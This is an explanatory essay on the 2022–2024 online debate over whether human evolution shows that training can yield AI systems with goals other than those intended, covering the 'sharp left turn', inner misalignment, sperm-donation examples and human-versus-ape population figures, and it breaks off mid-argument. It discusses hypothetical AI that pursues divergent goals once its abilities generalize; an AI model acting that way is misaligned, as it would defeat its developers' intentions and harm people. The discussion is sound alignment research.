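# Did Evolution Succeed at Aligning Humans? The Alignment Forum Dispute of 2022 to 2024

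## The argument from evolution and the terms it uses

The argument from evolution draws an analogy between natural selection and the training of artificial intelligence. Natural selection shaped human brains by preserving whichever genes spread, yet humans mostly do not try to spread their genes. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, take this as a warning that people could train a machine hard towards one goal and get a capable machine that pursues something else. Between 2022 and 2024, writers on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on its more technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, argued over whether the human case supports that warning, and a few thought it supported the opposite conclusion.

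The argument's terms come partly from evolutionary biology and partly from machine learning, and much of the dispute was about how the two sets correspond. A taste for sugar illustrates nearly all of the terms.

### Natural selection and fitness

Suppose early humans differed in how much they liked sweet things, and children tended to inherit their parents' liking. Food was scarce and ripe fruit was a good source of calories. People with a sweeter tooth ate more fruit, starved less often and on average left more children. This process, called natural selection, made the sweet tooth more common with each generation. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, list its ingredients: designs that reproduce, offspring that inherit the design, variation between designs, and differences in design that cause differences in reproduction.

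Differences in reproduction count as selection only when differences in design cause them. If a family leaves many children because a landslide happened to miss its cave, that is not evidence of selection for anything. The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) makes this point in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* against colleagues who equate selection with some individuals outbreeding others. He therefore treats fitness as a property of a design, not of an individual, and defines it as the average number of offspring that animals of that design produce.

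Fitness in the narrow sense, direct fitness, counts only an individual's own offspring. Inclusive genetic fitness (IGF, in the abbreviation that the disputants use) also counts the extra offspring that the individual's help brings to relatives, and discounts each by how closely the relative is related. The discount is one half for a full sibling, a quarter for a niece or nephew and an eighth for a first cousin, since those are the average shares of genes that they have in common by descent. A gene for helping can then spread when

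r × B > C

where r is the relatedness, B the gain to the relative and C the cost to the helper, both in expected offspring. Take a forager who finds a honeycomb. Eating it herself would add 0.1 to her expected number of children, and giving it to her hungry sister would add 0.3 to her sister's. By direct fitness she should keep it. By inclusive fitness she should hand it over, because half of 0.3 is 0.15. For a cousin the same gift would be worth less than 0.04, and she should eat the honey. (Whether a gene succeeds by its share of the gene pool or by its total number of copies is a separate matter, and it later became one of the sticking points.)

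No forager did this calculation or needed to. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, traces the sweet tooth through a chain of individuals: Adam liked sugar, ate an apple and reproduced, then Barbara did the same, then Charlie, and 2,763 generations later everyone carried the gene. "Evolution did it" is shorthand for that chain. The result is an adaptation, a trait that exists because it helped past carriers reproduce. Symons uses the same example, noting that a liking for sugar still counts as an adaptation even if it no longer helps anyone reproduce.

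### What the dispute took from machine learning

Engineers train a neural network by choosing a score and running a procedure, usually gradient descent, that repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to improve the score. The outer objective is what the score rewards. In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent and inclusive fitness to the score.

Such a process can produce something mechanical, like a plant that grows towards light, or something that works towards goals by itself. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander explains the difference with his refrigerator. Evolution gave him hunger, but he worked out how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. Similarly, people inherit a liking for sugar, but they had to think of beehives, cane plantations and vending machines. The human brain is in this sense an inner optimizer,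 a system that a selection or training process has produced and that itself pursues goals. Many of the posts call such a system a mesa-optimizer, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

The brain's goal here is sweetness, which is a proxy for fitness because the two went together in the ancestral environment. A forager who wanted sugar and one who wanted descendants would have climbed the same tree for fruit, so selection did not favour the desire for descendants over the desire for sugar. When an inner optimizer's goals differ from the outer objective in this way, alignment researchers call it inner misalignment.

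The difference shows after a distribution shift, a change from the conditions of selection or training to new ones. Human tongues have not changed since the Pleistocene, but people can now buy food in shops. In Yudkowsky's account, the sweet tooth now makes people want chocolate, so they overeat, gain weight, get fewer dates and reproduce less successfully, which is the reverse of what happened to Adam and Barbara.

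For Symons, a species has left its ancestral conditions once at least one feature of the environment to which it is adapted has moved outside its historic range, even if everything else stays the same. His example is the recent introduction of tobacco and cannabis to the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked them. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back the same day to earn enough to smoke for twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up food and other goods for tobacco and cannabis, and Efe men with fewer goods tended to have fewer wives.

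### Executing adaptations and maximizing fitness

Evolutionary psychologists had debated some of these questions long before anyone applied them to AI. In the 1980s, one school of researchers studied how people's current behaviour served their current fitness. The primatologist Robin Dunbar, whom both 1990 papers quote, suggested that the variety of social systems within a species might follow from a single deep rule, such as maximizing the number of offspring one rears to maturity. Researchers in this school would ask how eating cake helps a woman reproduce. The rival school, which included Symons, Tooby and Cosmides, would ask what mechanism makes cake attractive to her, and what that mechanism did for people whose only sweet foods were fruit and honey.

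Symons argues that a brain cannot contain Dunbar's rule. A brain built on it would be like a chess program whose only instruction is "win", which specifies the result but gives no way to find the moves that lead to it. Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection built present-day bodies and brains under past conditions, so behaviour can suit the present only as far as the present resembles the past. They think the underlying mistake is to confuse selection, which resembles goal-seeking, with the mechanisms in the mind that really do seek goals, and so to conclude that evolution's "goal" must also be the organism's.

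Yudkowsky's 2007 post brought this idea to the readers who would later argue about AI. Its title shortens Tooby and Cosmides's statement that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation-executer acts on its evolved drives without calculating how they affect its fitness. Yudkowsky writes that someone who deliberately aimed to maximize inclusive fitness would never eat a cookie unless starving.

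One commenter objected that the contrast confuses "how" with "why", since a chess computer also merely executes instructions, and doing so is how it maximizes the value of its position. The reply was that a chess computer does compute that value, whereas animals don't compute their fitness and will do useless things in unusual circumstances. That seems right, but it leaves open whether something can serve a goal well without representing it, which the later dispute discussed at much greater length.

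By 2022 the distinction was widely accepted on the forum. The LessWrong wiki entry *Adaptation executors* calls it a central principle of evolutionary biology. Jacob Cannell, who became the most determined opponent of the argument from evolution, accepts the psychology behind it. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue with the user TekhneMakre, he describes the brain as pursuing a complex proxy of fitness that varies from person to person. A few commenters held that some people aim at fitness directly, but most of the disagreement was over what follows from the fact that most people don't.

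Symons had already argued that there is no "fitness-maximizing track" for behaviour to leave, because fitness-maximizing is present neither in the organism's design nor in any designer. This fits poorly with how AI researchers used his school's work. If he is right, it is not obvious what humans are supposed to be misaligned with.

### The argument as it stood in June 2022

Two posts gave the argument the form that later responses addressed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wrote the 2007 post, published the first, *AGI Ruin*, on 5 June 2022. It is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that even hard training on an exact loss function (the score that training tries to lower) does not give the AI an explicit representation of that function that it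 will pursue when circumstances change. His evidence is that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive fitness, and theirs is "the only case we know about" in which such a process produced general intelligence. He adds a brief theoretical argument that a search with limited resources stops at the first solutions that score well, and these do not have the score itself as their goal.

In item 15, Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour stopped tracking fitness some time after people took up farming, which he places some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. The change came with a burst of technology, including contraception, that was very fast by the standards of natural selection. People also began to reflect on themselves more, and culture began to shape them more. Many things that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. He expects something similar after a sharp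 gain in an AI's abilities, and a long stretch of good behaviour beforehand would be poor evidence against it.

Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published the second post, *A central AI alignment problem*, later that month. It predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities will at some point extend to domains far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its good behaviour will not. Soares's central analogy is with apes, which ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of their genes, because they could not reason about genes. Humans can, but they did not start eating and having sex in order to spread their genes. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment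 of good food and make them calculate their genetic fitness instead.

Soares thinks the asymmetry arises because learning systems can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from very different tasks, so they tend to become competent from many starting points. Nothing comparable pulls them towards any particular goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point in item 21, where he says reality "hits back" at a false belief, because predictions based on it fail, but not at a goal that happened to match the score in training and diverges elsewhere. In a footnote, Soares observes that clever people are eager to have more accurate beliefs but not to swap their love of good meals for explicit fitness calculations.

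Neither author sets the argument out in premises. Put that way, it goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. In the ancestral environment, the drives that selection produced led to behaviour that served fitness, although nobody could reason about fitness.
3. Humans then became able to reason about it, and their abilities reached far beyond ancestral conditions, as far as the Moon.
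4. They did not adopt fitness as their goal. They kept the old drives and pursued them by new means, contraception among them.
5. So a process that optimizes for one thing can produce a general intelligence that pursues another, and the gap may open only once its abilities generalize.
6. Gradient descent is a process of the same broad kind, so without some specific remedy AI developers should expect the same result.

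The last step is the most important to the argument and has the least support. Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that gradient descent differs from natural selection in ways that matter, and called it a likely rationalization because humans are the only data point. Soares says he is summarizing his position instead of arguing for it. A commenter under his post answered that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between AI training and human evolution, so the human example alone cannot show which methods will work. That is a fair objection to using the analogy to guide research. It is less effective against the weaker claim in step 5, for which a single clear case would be enough. Much of the later dispute was about whether the human case is clear.

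### The main posts, June 2022 to January 2025

- **5 June 2022.** Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* cites human evolution as the one known case of an outer process producing general intelligence.
- **June 2022.** Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* introduces the sharp left turn and the example of condoms.
- **4 October 2022.** Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, defends the premise that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value.
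- **11 April 2023.** Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the sudden rise of human abilities to causes peculiar to evolution.
- **October 2023.** Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, counts the size of the human population as a success by evolution's own measure.
- **19 October 2023.** TekhneMakre and Cannell open their dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*
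- **November 2023.** Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the first premise as a misleading shorthand.
- **March 2024.** A post titled *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* proposes a different target for the comparison.
- **28 January 2025.** Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reviews the debate and tries to reconcile its two sides.

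## The claim that humans do not try to maximize fitness

By October 2022 Soares had met enough resistance to one premise of the argument to write a separate post in its defence. He thought that his critics were running three claims together:

- Humans do not literally optimize for inclusive genetic fitness, and they regularly trade it off against other things they value.
- If an AI's goals included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.
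- AIs will not by default be nice enough to leave humanity a significant share of the universe.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares hopes that nobody will dispute the claim that humans do not try to maximize fitness. He expects more argument over the comparison with AI, and leaves the topic of niceness for later. Several commenters did dispute the claim about humans, and most of the discussion was about it.

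### Offers a fitness maximizer would accept

Soares describes offers that ought to appeal to anyone whose goal is fitness, and asks whether the reader would accept them. In one, someone offers to remove the reader's enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art. A new module would do what this enjoyment evolved to do, such as getting people to settle in safe places with plenty of food, and would do it better because it calculates further ahead. Soares would refuse. In case the reader objects that people who enjoy art attract more partners, he adds an adjustment that raises the reader's attractiveness by exactly as much as the loss would lower it. Fitness is then no longer a reason to refuse, so anyone who still objects is attached to the sights themselves.

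Many people love their children and want more of them, which looks close to wanting fitness. To distinguish the two, Soares also asks whether these people would think almost everything of value was lost if their children moved onto silicon and no longer had genomes. He expects the parents would still love them.

The bluntest offer is that the reader dies now and something else uses their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximizer could hardly hope for better. Someone might refuse simply because they don't want to die, but Soares objects to the replacement's goal. He says he would gladly accept if it instead pursued what he would want on full reflection (his "coherent extrapolated volition").

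The user TurnTrout thought the question about genomes was unfair because nobody has defined fitness well enough to answer it. The ancestral record is equally consistent with selection for DNA and with selection for a pattern of information that DNA happened to carry and a computer could carry too. If selection was for the pattern, a parent with silicon children has lost nothing. Soares partly agrees, since he says later in the post that evolution cannot want anything. The objection is weaker against the offers about scenery and replacement, because they don't depend on what genes are made of.

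Soares also raises a difficulty for his own argument. If a small change to human psychology could greatly raise fitness, selection should have made it already, so perhaps people are about as good at raising their fitness as minds like theirs can be. TurnTrout gives this objection less weight than Soares does, arguing that selection acts on genes and cannot directly adjust something like a person's readiness to cheat on a partner when a good opportunity comes up. A psychological change that looks small could therefore have raised fitness a lot even if selection had no way to make it.

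Shoshannah Tekofsky, who believed that some people do maximize fitness, suspected that readers were put off by the brain surgery. In a post now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, she replaces it with pills. One makes the healthiest foods taste best and another makes healthy surroundings the most enjoyable, and she expects most people to take at least one. She also imagines a genie who has found the reader's perfect partner, who will die in convulsions if ever exposed to fine art. She thinks most single people would still want to meet this partner. She adds that losing all pleasure in sights might be bad for fitness, because people use that pleasure to manage their moods.

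Her versions are less frightening, but they are worse tests. One commenter would have taken the food pill to lose weight and live longer, and noticed that having more children was not among the reasons. A perfect partner is also attractive for many reasons besides children. Tekofsky turned down the offer of death and replacement, which has no such side benefits, and conceded that this made her a "mediocre" optimizer.

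Martin Randall objected to the whole method. He argued that saying you would give up beauty for more descendants does not help your prospects in present-day culture, so someone who really was maximizing fitness would answer no, as Soares does. Alex Flint replied that people can ask themselves the question in private. Randall answered that a claim about humans in general requires people to share what they find, and that the private answer would probably also be no. People are not perfect liars, so they can benefit from deceiving themselves, and those who expect an embarrassing answer may avoid looking for it.

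Randall did not think this showed that people secretly try to maximize fitness. Any realistic theory of human values predicts that people mostly say and think what is socially acceptable. But if both hypotheses predict a refusal, a refusal is weak evidence for either, and Soares's thought experiments explain his claim better than they prove it. What people do when they could easily have more descendants without anyone knowing is stronger evidence.

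### Sperm banks

Sperm banks pay their donors. TekhneMakre pointed out under Soares's post that if men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would pay to donate. A donor gets biological children whom other people raise at their own expense. Yet most men have never had their sperm tested to see whether a bank would take it. TekhneMakre called this a blatant and nearly universal failure to maximize fitness. In a later thread under Cannell's post, a commenter wrote that men who did maximize fitness would pay their life savings to donate.

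Randall had looked into sperm donation and thought it a less clear example. By Randall's figures, sperm banks accept between 1% and 10% of applicants, and customers then pass over a substantial share of the men accepted. Donors must also come in regularly and abstain from orgasm between visits, which can make it harder to find a partner. TekhneMakre granted these points but still considered the example decisive.

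In a later comment on Sotala's 2023 post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern told readers that by continuing to read they were forfeiting "much more than 10,000% more fitness", which men could have at almost no cost. The baseline is a man with the median number of children. If that number is two, a 10,000% gain means 200 extra children. A donor child counts the same toward inclusive fitness as any other biological child.

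Some donors do reach such numbers. *Ethical sperm donation*, a page on Gwern's website, quotes a press report about a man who learned from a registry of donor families that he had 70 children. By 2013 he appeared to have more than 200 and had not stopped. He is far from typical, but according to another article quoted there, the average donor at Cryos, a large Danish sperm bank, can assume that he has fathered 25. For a man who would otherwise have two children, 25 more is a gain of 1,250%.

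The expected gain for a man who has not yet applied also depends on his chance of being accepted. With Randall's acceptance rates and the Cryos average, he can expect between 0.25 and 2.5 extra children, a gain of 12.5% to 125%. Gwern's figure therefore describes an unusually prolific donor, not what a typical reader could have expected. But these lower estimates do little to support the idea that men maximize fitness, because even 12.5% is a large gain by the standards of natural selection, and a man can find out whether he is among the few per cent who are accepted by doing little more than applying.

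Men can also donate without a sperm bank. Another commenter on Sotala's post put the cost of a donation arranged over the internet at about $125, mostly for overnight shipping, and the chance of pregnancy at 10% per cycle. At that rate, each pregnancy would take roughly ten shipments and $1,250, which the recipient often pays. Two hundred pregnancies would take about 2,000 shipments, or nineteen years at two a week. "Next to no cost" is too strong a description of that effort, but a donor whose recipients pay for shipping would need little more than time to father his first few children.

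Ignorance explains part of the reluctance to donate sperm. A Texas donor quoted on the same page had heard that five children was a safe estimate and that more than ten would be very rare. But Gwern's argument was about people who know how many children a donor can have. They can read a comment, work out what would follow from donating and act on it, without waiting thousands of years for selection to give men a strong desire for babies. Almost none of the comment's readers donated, though they had the information and the ability.

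Sotala answered that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them. He thought this was enough to explain why people don't donate. He felt that talk of an inner optimizer diverging from its objective suggested that humans had once donated until something in their heads made them stop.

This seems right as an explanation of people's behaviour, and it is close to what Soares was claiming. Someone who wanted to spread their genes could donate to a sperm bank even if none of their ancestors had, just as someone who wants money can trade shares even if none of their ancestors did. If people will only do what selection favoured directly, then they do not have fitness as a goal. Sotala's disagreement with Soares was over whether anyone should have expected them to have it.

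Cannell replied to Gwern that the argument from sperm banks works only if anything less than a maximal score by most individuals counts as failure. He argued that evolution works by running huge numbers of experiments, most of which must fail. Engineers do not judge a training run by the network's state at a random point, and he thought evolution should likewise be judged by its most successful products, such as Genghis Khan and modern sperm donors. He held that evolution has kept a large enough group of people who explicitly optimize for fitness even now, and that their genes would become more common if other people's drives failed too often.

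That may be a good defence of evolution, but it gives up the claim that humans in general maximize fitness. It also assumes that prolific donors must be aiming at fitness because they achieve it. Gwern credited them only with a highly unusual urge to have many offspring. A post about prolific donors on a blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics suggested that any genes for wanting to donate might work through narcissism. It added that people cannot value genetic fitness very highly, or they would be clamouring for bigger families.

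Tekofsky offered a more extreme case, a fertility doctor who used his own sperm on his patients. Gwern replied that even such doctors did not come close to maximizing their fitness. None of the doctors Gwern had read about had lobbied or bribed colleagues to use him as their only donor. None seemed to have spent money on fathering more children either, although a doctor's savings could have paid for a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Tekofsky knew surrogacy as mostly illegal in Europe and had assumed that it would get a doctor into more trouble than swapping samples. Another commenter wondered whether the man had gone into fertility medicine for this purpose or had only noticed the opportunity later.

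### Egg donation

Women have a similar opportunity, though it is harder to use. Ben Pace put the historical limit at about 50 children, one every nine months for a woman's whole reproductive life, and noted that she has hundreds of thousands of eggs. With egg removal, storage and surrogates, he suspected that many women could have 50 to 100 children and a few could have tens of thousands. He had no worked-out plan, but he thought that a world of fitness maximizers would have built a market around the technology, in which poor women spent more than half their lives pregnant for pay and rich women had thousands of children.

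Tekofsky thought this ignored the backlash. A woman who hired surrogates on that scale would face condemnation and perhaps punishment, and her children might be shunned long after her death, which could leave her with fewer grandchildren. This is a fair explanation of why women don't attempt tens of thousands, but it does not explain why so few make smaller, more respectable attempts. Thomas Kwa observed that the average woman who wants to raise excellent children does not also donate eggs, look for ways around the limits on donation, or get her male relatives to donate sperm. In terms of inclusive fitness, a brother's donor child is worth half as much to her as a child of her own, and she would only have to persuade him to donate.

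### Quality of children and selection still under way

Few parents want as many children as possible regardless of how they turn out. Tekofsky knew people, most of them women, who based every major decision on the quality and quantity of their offspring. They might give up fertile years to wait for a better partner, or put off children until they had more money. She argued that raising fewer children well can lead to more descendants, since people who grow up in bad homes seem less likely to have children themselves.

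This trade-off is real, and it makes a small family hard to interpret by itself. The user tailcalled thought that parents nevertheless put far more effort into quality than fitness would justify. Modern societies are so safe that children survive without much effort, so if extra effort increased fitness at all, it would probably be by persuading the children to maximize fitness too. Rob Bensinger argued that since richer countries have lower birth rates, the best strategy might be to have many poor children with few options. Even if that is false, parents who cared only about fitness would consider it seriously, and it would be strange for them to feel revulsion. Tekofsky conceded that poorer parents do tend to have more children. She suggested that richer parents might be overestimating how much quality helps, which would make them bad optimizers but still optimizers. Or they might be betting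 that a few descendants will become extremely successful, like the Dutch families who have kept and increased fortunes made 400 years ago.

Those replies save the hypothesis by making it harder to test. If people count as maximizing fitness when they have large families, and as maximizing it badly when they have small ones, family size cannot be evidence against the hypothesis. Donation is better evidence because it mostly avoids the trade-off. Any children the donor is raising lose little, and the donor-conceived children are raised by other parents who badly want a child.

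Tekofsky also argued that humans are still adapting to contraception. A desire for sex used to produce children reliably but no longer does, so selection now favours people who want children for their own sake. She expected most people to descend from them after a few generations in a stable environment. Several commenters accepted at least the direction of this forecast. But it concerns people whom selection may produce later, and one commenter pointed out that it makes evolution, not any human, the fitness maximizer. The same commenter doubted that selection could give even those later people the abstract goal of maximizing fitness, and thought it more likely to make them receptive to whatever accompanies large families, such as Mormonism. Kwa added that an AI might not go through further rounds of selection after its circumstances change.

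### Satisficing, and the spread of ideas

PashaKamyshev accused Soares of assuming that everyone's mind resembles his own, and reported having thought just like Soares before marrying and having a child. PashaKamyshev would consider giving up the enjoyment of sights for ten more children and the money to start them off well, as long as the trade didn't take away any abilities. In this account, most people satisfice, meaning they aim for enough children of sufficient quality and slow down once they have them. Some may really be maximizers who hold back because civilization is in effect an agreement not to compete too aggressively, and they fear what happens to people who break it.

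The main part of this account supports the claim in Soares's title, because someone who stops at enough is not maximizing. The suggestion about holding back challenges the claim more, because a cautious maximizer and an ordinary parent would look alike. But sperm donation is legal, often anonymous, and welcomed by recipients, so a man who held back only because he feared his neighbours should be eager to donate.

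The user averros made a more radical objection, arguing that genes are only half of what evolves in humans because ideas and customs (memes, in Richard Dawkins's sense) also reproduce, vary and compete, and do so much faster than genes. Family trees of human populations closely match those of languages, which averros took as evidence that genetic and cultural evolution are tightly linked. On this view, a fitness measure that leaves out memes is meaningless, and including them makes sense of much puzzling behaviour.

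The user "the gears to ascension" applied this to sperm banks, arguing that donors pass on genes but have no say in how the child grows up, and that parents want to pass on their outlook as well. TekhneMakre replied that fathering a child increases the donor's genetic fitness no matter who raises the child. "The gears to ascension" then argued that humans share nearly all their genes, so a person's fitness should include the survival of the whole group. TekhneMakre answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and that nearly all the selection that builds complex organs such as brains works this way.

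Counting memes as well as genes probably describes human motives better, since many people would rather be remembered for a book than have a fifth child. But it is a weak defence of the idea that humans maximize something. A childless monk who writes hymns and a farmer with twelve children can both count as successes, and nobody has said how to weigh hymns against children. Flint asked "the gears to ascension" whether people maximize genes or memes, since a person could not coherently maximize both. The reply was memes, though the difference was hard to define. The drives in Soares's argument also evolved under selection on genes, so if people now serve their ideas at their genes' expense, that looks more like an example of his point than an objection to it.

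### What Tekofsky withdrew

Tekofsky later marked her post as deprecated and wrote at the top that she no longer endorsed its title or its point. She had been relying on the everyday sense of "optimizer" and her own feeling of optimizing, while Soares meant something stricter. Her example is a student who spends every waking moment studying except for one evening a week with a partner. This student is optimizing for grades in ordinary speech, but not in mathematics or computer science, where the word would mean always choosing the option that gives the best grades.

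She held on to one observation from her first pregnancy, when she had begun to experience herself as part of an organism that extended over generations, with needs that came before her own. This had seemed to her so close to a drive for fitness that denying that humans have one was plainly wrong. A commenter replied that a fitness maximizer would have felt that way before the pregnancy, and also about her cousins and their children, though less strongly. (The commenter gives weights of an eighth and a sixteenth, which are their relatedness to her; relative to her own child, the weights would be a quarter and an eighth.) Since the feeling began with motherhood and concerned her own line, it looks like an evolved mechanism for mothers to love their children. The commenter wrote that evolution may have had fitness reasons for it, but "that doesn't make them your reasons".

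The strict sense of "optimizer" makes it trivial that humans do not optimize for fitness, because nobody with a finite brain always picks the best option for any goal. The same commenter proposed a more useful criterion, which is whether someone keeps up an open-ended, inventive search for further ways to get much more of the thing. Another suggested a test for a man of average intelligence who claims to want as many children as possible. He is told that donating sperm would produce more babies than all the unprotected sex he could have. If he immediately gives up sex to save his sperm for the clinic, he is a maximizer, even if his earlier methods were poor.

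People search inventively for money, status and better food, but only a few search that way for ways to leave descendants. On this reading, Soares's claim about humans is substantial and correct about their behaviour. A commenter under Cannell's post thought it almost certain that someone knows what inclusive fitness is and explicitly wants to maximize it, which Soares can accept.

### From fitness to goodness

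The claim that humans do not try to maximize fitness does not show that evolution failed. One commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* thought this claim should be uncontroversial and wondered why it mattered, since genes have made plenty of copies of themselves without building their own "goal" into the bodies that carry them. Soares answers this with his second claim. Human values do include something close to fitness, a love of children, but he argues that an AI whose goals included something equally close to goodness would still produce a poor future.

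Soares argues that the best outcome by one standard tends to lie at an extreme, where standards that agree in ordinary cases tend to disagree. Loving one's children and spreading one's genes were almost the same thing on the savanna, but they could separate completely once people can have children without genomes. Soares imagines an AI in the same position, which invents "goodness-condoms" that let it fully satisfy its own goals without any of the fun that humans wanted from the future. He adds that human values are more complicated than fitness and therefore harder to pass on to an AI.

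Soares's reasoning seemed absurd to TurnTrout because it implied that TurnTrout and a copy who differed only in valuing coffee at $40 a month should become badly misaligned as soon as either began to optimize in earnest. TurnTrout also questioned the point about complexity, because how hard it is to pass on values depends on the system that learns them, and human brains acquire human values all the time. Quintin Pope said in the same thread that the way brains form values made the comparison with evolution nearly useless.

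The coffee example shows that a difference in goals need not lead to disaster. The copy wants nearly everything that TurnTrout wants, so a world that suited one would suit the other very well. Condoms are different, because they let people have the sex they want without passing on their genes. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on an AI's goals relating to goodness as sex relates to fitness. He gives some reasons to fear that but no way to tell how likely it is. He mentions one reason for hope, which is that an AI with limited computing power, surrounded by others who must decide whether to trust it, would face much the same pressures that made humans fair and honest. He calls this wishful thinking and puts off the argument.

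Gwern drew the same conclusion from sperm banks, arguing that if AI served human values only as well as people serve fitness, the prospects would be poor. He was comparing how many descendants people have with how many they could have had. Cannell instead compared humans with other apes and reached the opposite conclusion.

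## The claim that human numbers show evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI safety and neuroscience, agrees with Soares that most people do not think about spreading their genes, but he denies that this matters. His October 2023 post, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans have been enormously successful at spreading their genes anyway.

Cannell begins with the fear that a powerful optimization process, such as the AI industry, might produce an inner optimizer with its own goals, which takes over and leaves the outer objective with a score at or near zero. For AI, zero would mean human extinction. To check whether this happened to evolution, he looks at evolution's score after human brains took over. He counts copies of the genes that define the species, though he thinks any reasonable measure would give the same answer (his critics disputed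 whether total copies are a reasonable measure). On his scale, 1 is a mild success, roughly what one would expect from a randomly chosen great ape species, and he says humans score more than 10,000.

Cannell argues that if evolution had lost control of humans, they should not have reached ten thousand times the usual population. He concludes that any gap between what people want and what spreads their genes has had little effect. If AI turned out as well for humans as brains did for human genes, he writes, it would be the "positive singularity of our wildest dreams".

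The argument appeals partly because people would also judge an AI by its results. Someone whose AI had cured every disease would not much care whether it contained an explicit representation of human welfare. Soares's thought experiments are about what goes on inside people's heads, while Cannell thinks that only the outcome counts.

### Humans and other great apes

Cannell's post gives no working for the ratio, but it is easy to check. There were about 8.2 billion people in July 2026 according to the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), or 8.3 billion according to the UN projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). For the African apes, CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a status report for the treaty on trade in endangered species, has estimates for each subspecies. *Asian Great Ape Population Decline by Taxon, in Descending Order of Abundance* has the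 same for orangutans. Adding up the subspecies and dividing 8.2 billion by the totals gives:

| Species | Estimated number | People per ape |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 332,000–459,000 | 18,000–25,000 |
| Western gorilla | 316,000 | 26,000 |
| Bornean orangutan | 134,000 | 61,000 |
| Bonobo | 15,000–20,000 | 410,000–550,000 |
| Sumatran orangutan | 13,900 | 590,000 |
| Eastern gorilla | 4,700 | 1.75 million |
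| Tapanuli orangutan | 800 | 10 million |

The ape figures are rough, because surveyors in Africa mostly count sleeping nests, which leaves out infants, and the bonobo figure is a minimum. Even so, humans outnumber every other great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. If a typical draw means the middle species of the seven, the bonobo, Cannell's "more than four orders of magnitude" understates the ratio, which is more than five orders of magnitude. The seven species together number fewer than a million, or roughly one animal for every 9,000 people.

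Some of this gap exists because humans have reduced the numbers of other apes. CITES lists habitat loss, poaching, disease and illegal trade as the main threats. Grauer's gorillas, a subspecies of eastern gorilla, fell from an estimated 16,900 in 1995 to 3,800 by 2015. Bornean orangutans declined by more than half between 1999 and 2015. If chimpanzees were two and a half times as numerous, humans would no longer outnumber them by 10,000 to one. But bonobos would have to be at least forty times as numerous, so Cannell's figure for a typical ape would still hold after any likely correction.

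Cannell also thinks that no species has ever risen so fast, but that depends on how one measures the rise. The human population is growing by 0.83% a year, according to Statistics Times, while the mountain gorilla population of the Virunga volcanoes grew by 3.7% a year between 2003 and 2010. In absolute numbers, humans are growing far faster, because 0.83% of the human population is 69 million people, more than seventy times the number of all other great apes alive.

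He adds that humans are on course to be the most successful species ever "if current trends continue", which he calls another story. The trends have changed somewhat since he wrote. A commenter under his post noted that women were having 2.3 children on average, more than the 2.1 that keep a population stable. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary of the UN's 2024 projections, gives the same figure, down from 3.3 in 1990. But Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity is now probably below replacement for the first time ever. The population will still grow for decades, and the UN projects a peak of a little over 10 billion. It would then have to fall below about 4 billion before chimpanzees came within a factor of 10,000. Cannell's claim about the present will therefore hold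 for a long time, whatever happens to the trend.

### Inferring alignment from the score

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, the dialogue with TekhneMakre that followed the post, Cannell puts his argument in symbols. E(W) is the score of a world W by evolution's standard, and B(W) is its score by the standard of human brains. W[0] is the world before brains began to reshape it and W[T] is the world now:

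W[T] = opt(W[0], B(W))

E(W[T]) = large

The first line means that the present world is largely the result of people pursuing what their brains value. The second means that this world nevertheless scores very high on fitness. In principle, Cannell would compare E and B directly by taking their dot product over possible worlds, which is high when the same worlds do well on both. He thinks this is impossible in practice because B is a complicated proxy that differs from person to person. But anyone can check how well the world that B produced scores on E. If B had been badly at odds with E, thousands of years of optimizing for B should have made that score very low. The score rose instead, which he thinks limits how large the misalignment can be.

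This argument works only if E is the right measure and "large" means far above an ordinary ape, not close to what people could have achieved. Both assumptions were disputed at length. The argument also requires that the pursuit of B raised E, and that the size of the increase reflects how well B agrees with E, not just how powerful brains are.

That last condition is the hardest to meet, as a toy model with invented numbers shows. Let R be the number of people that the available food, land and medicine could support, and s the share of that capacity that people actually turn into descendants, so that

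E = s × R

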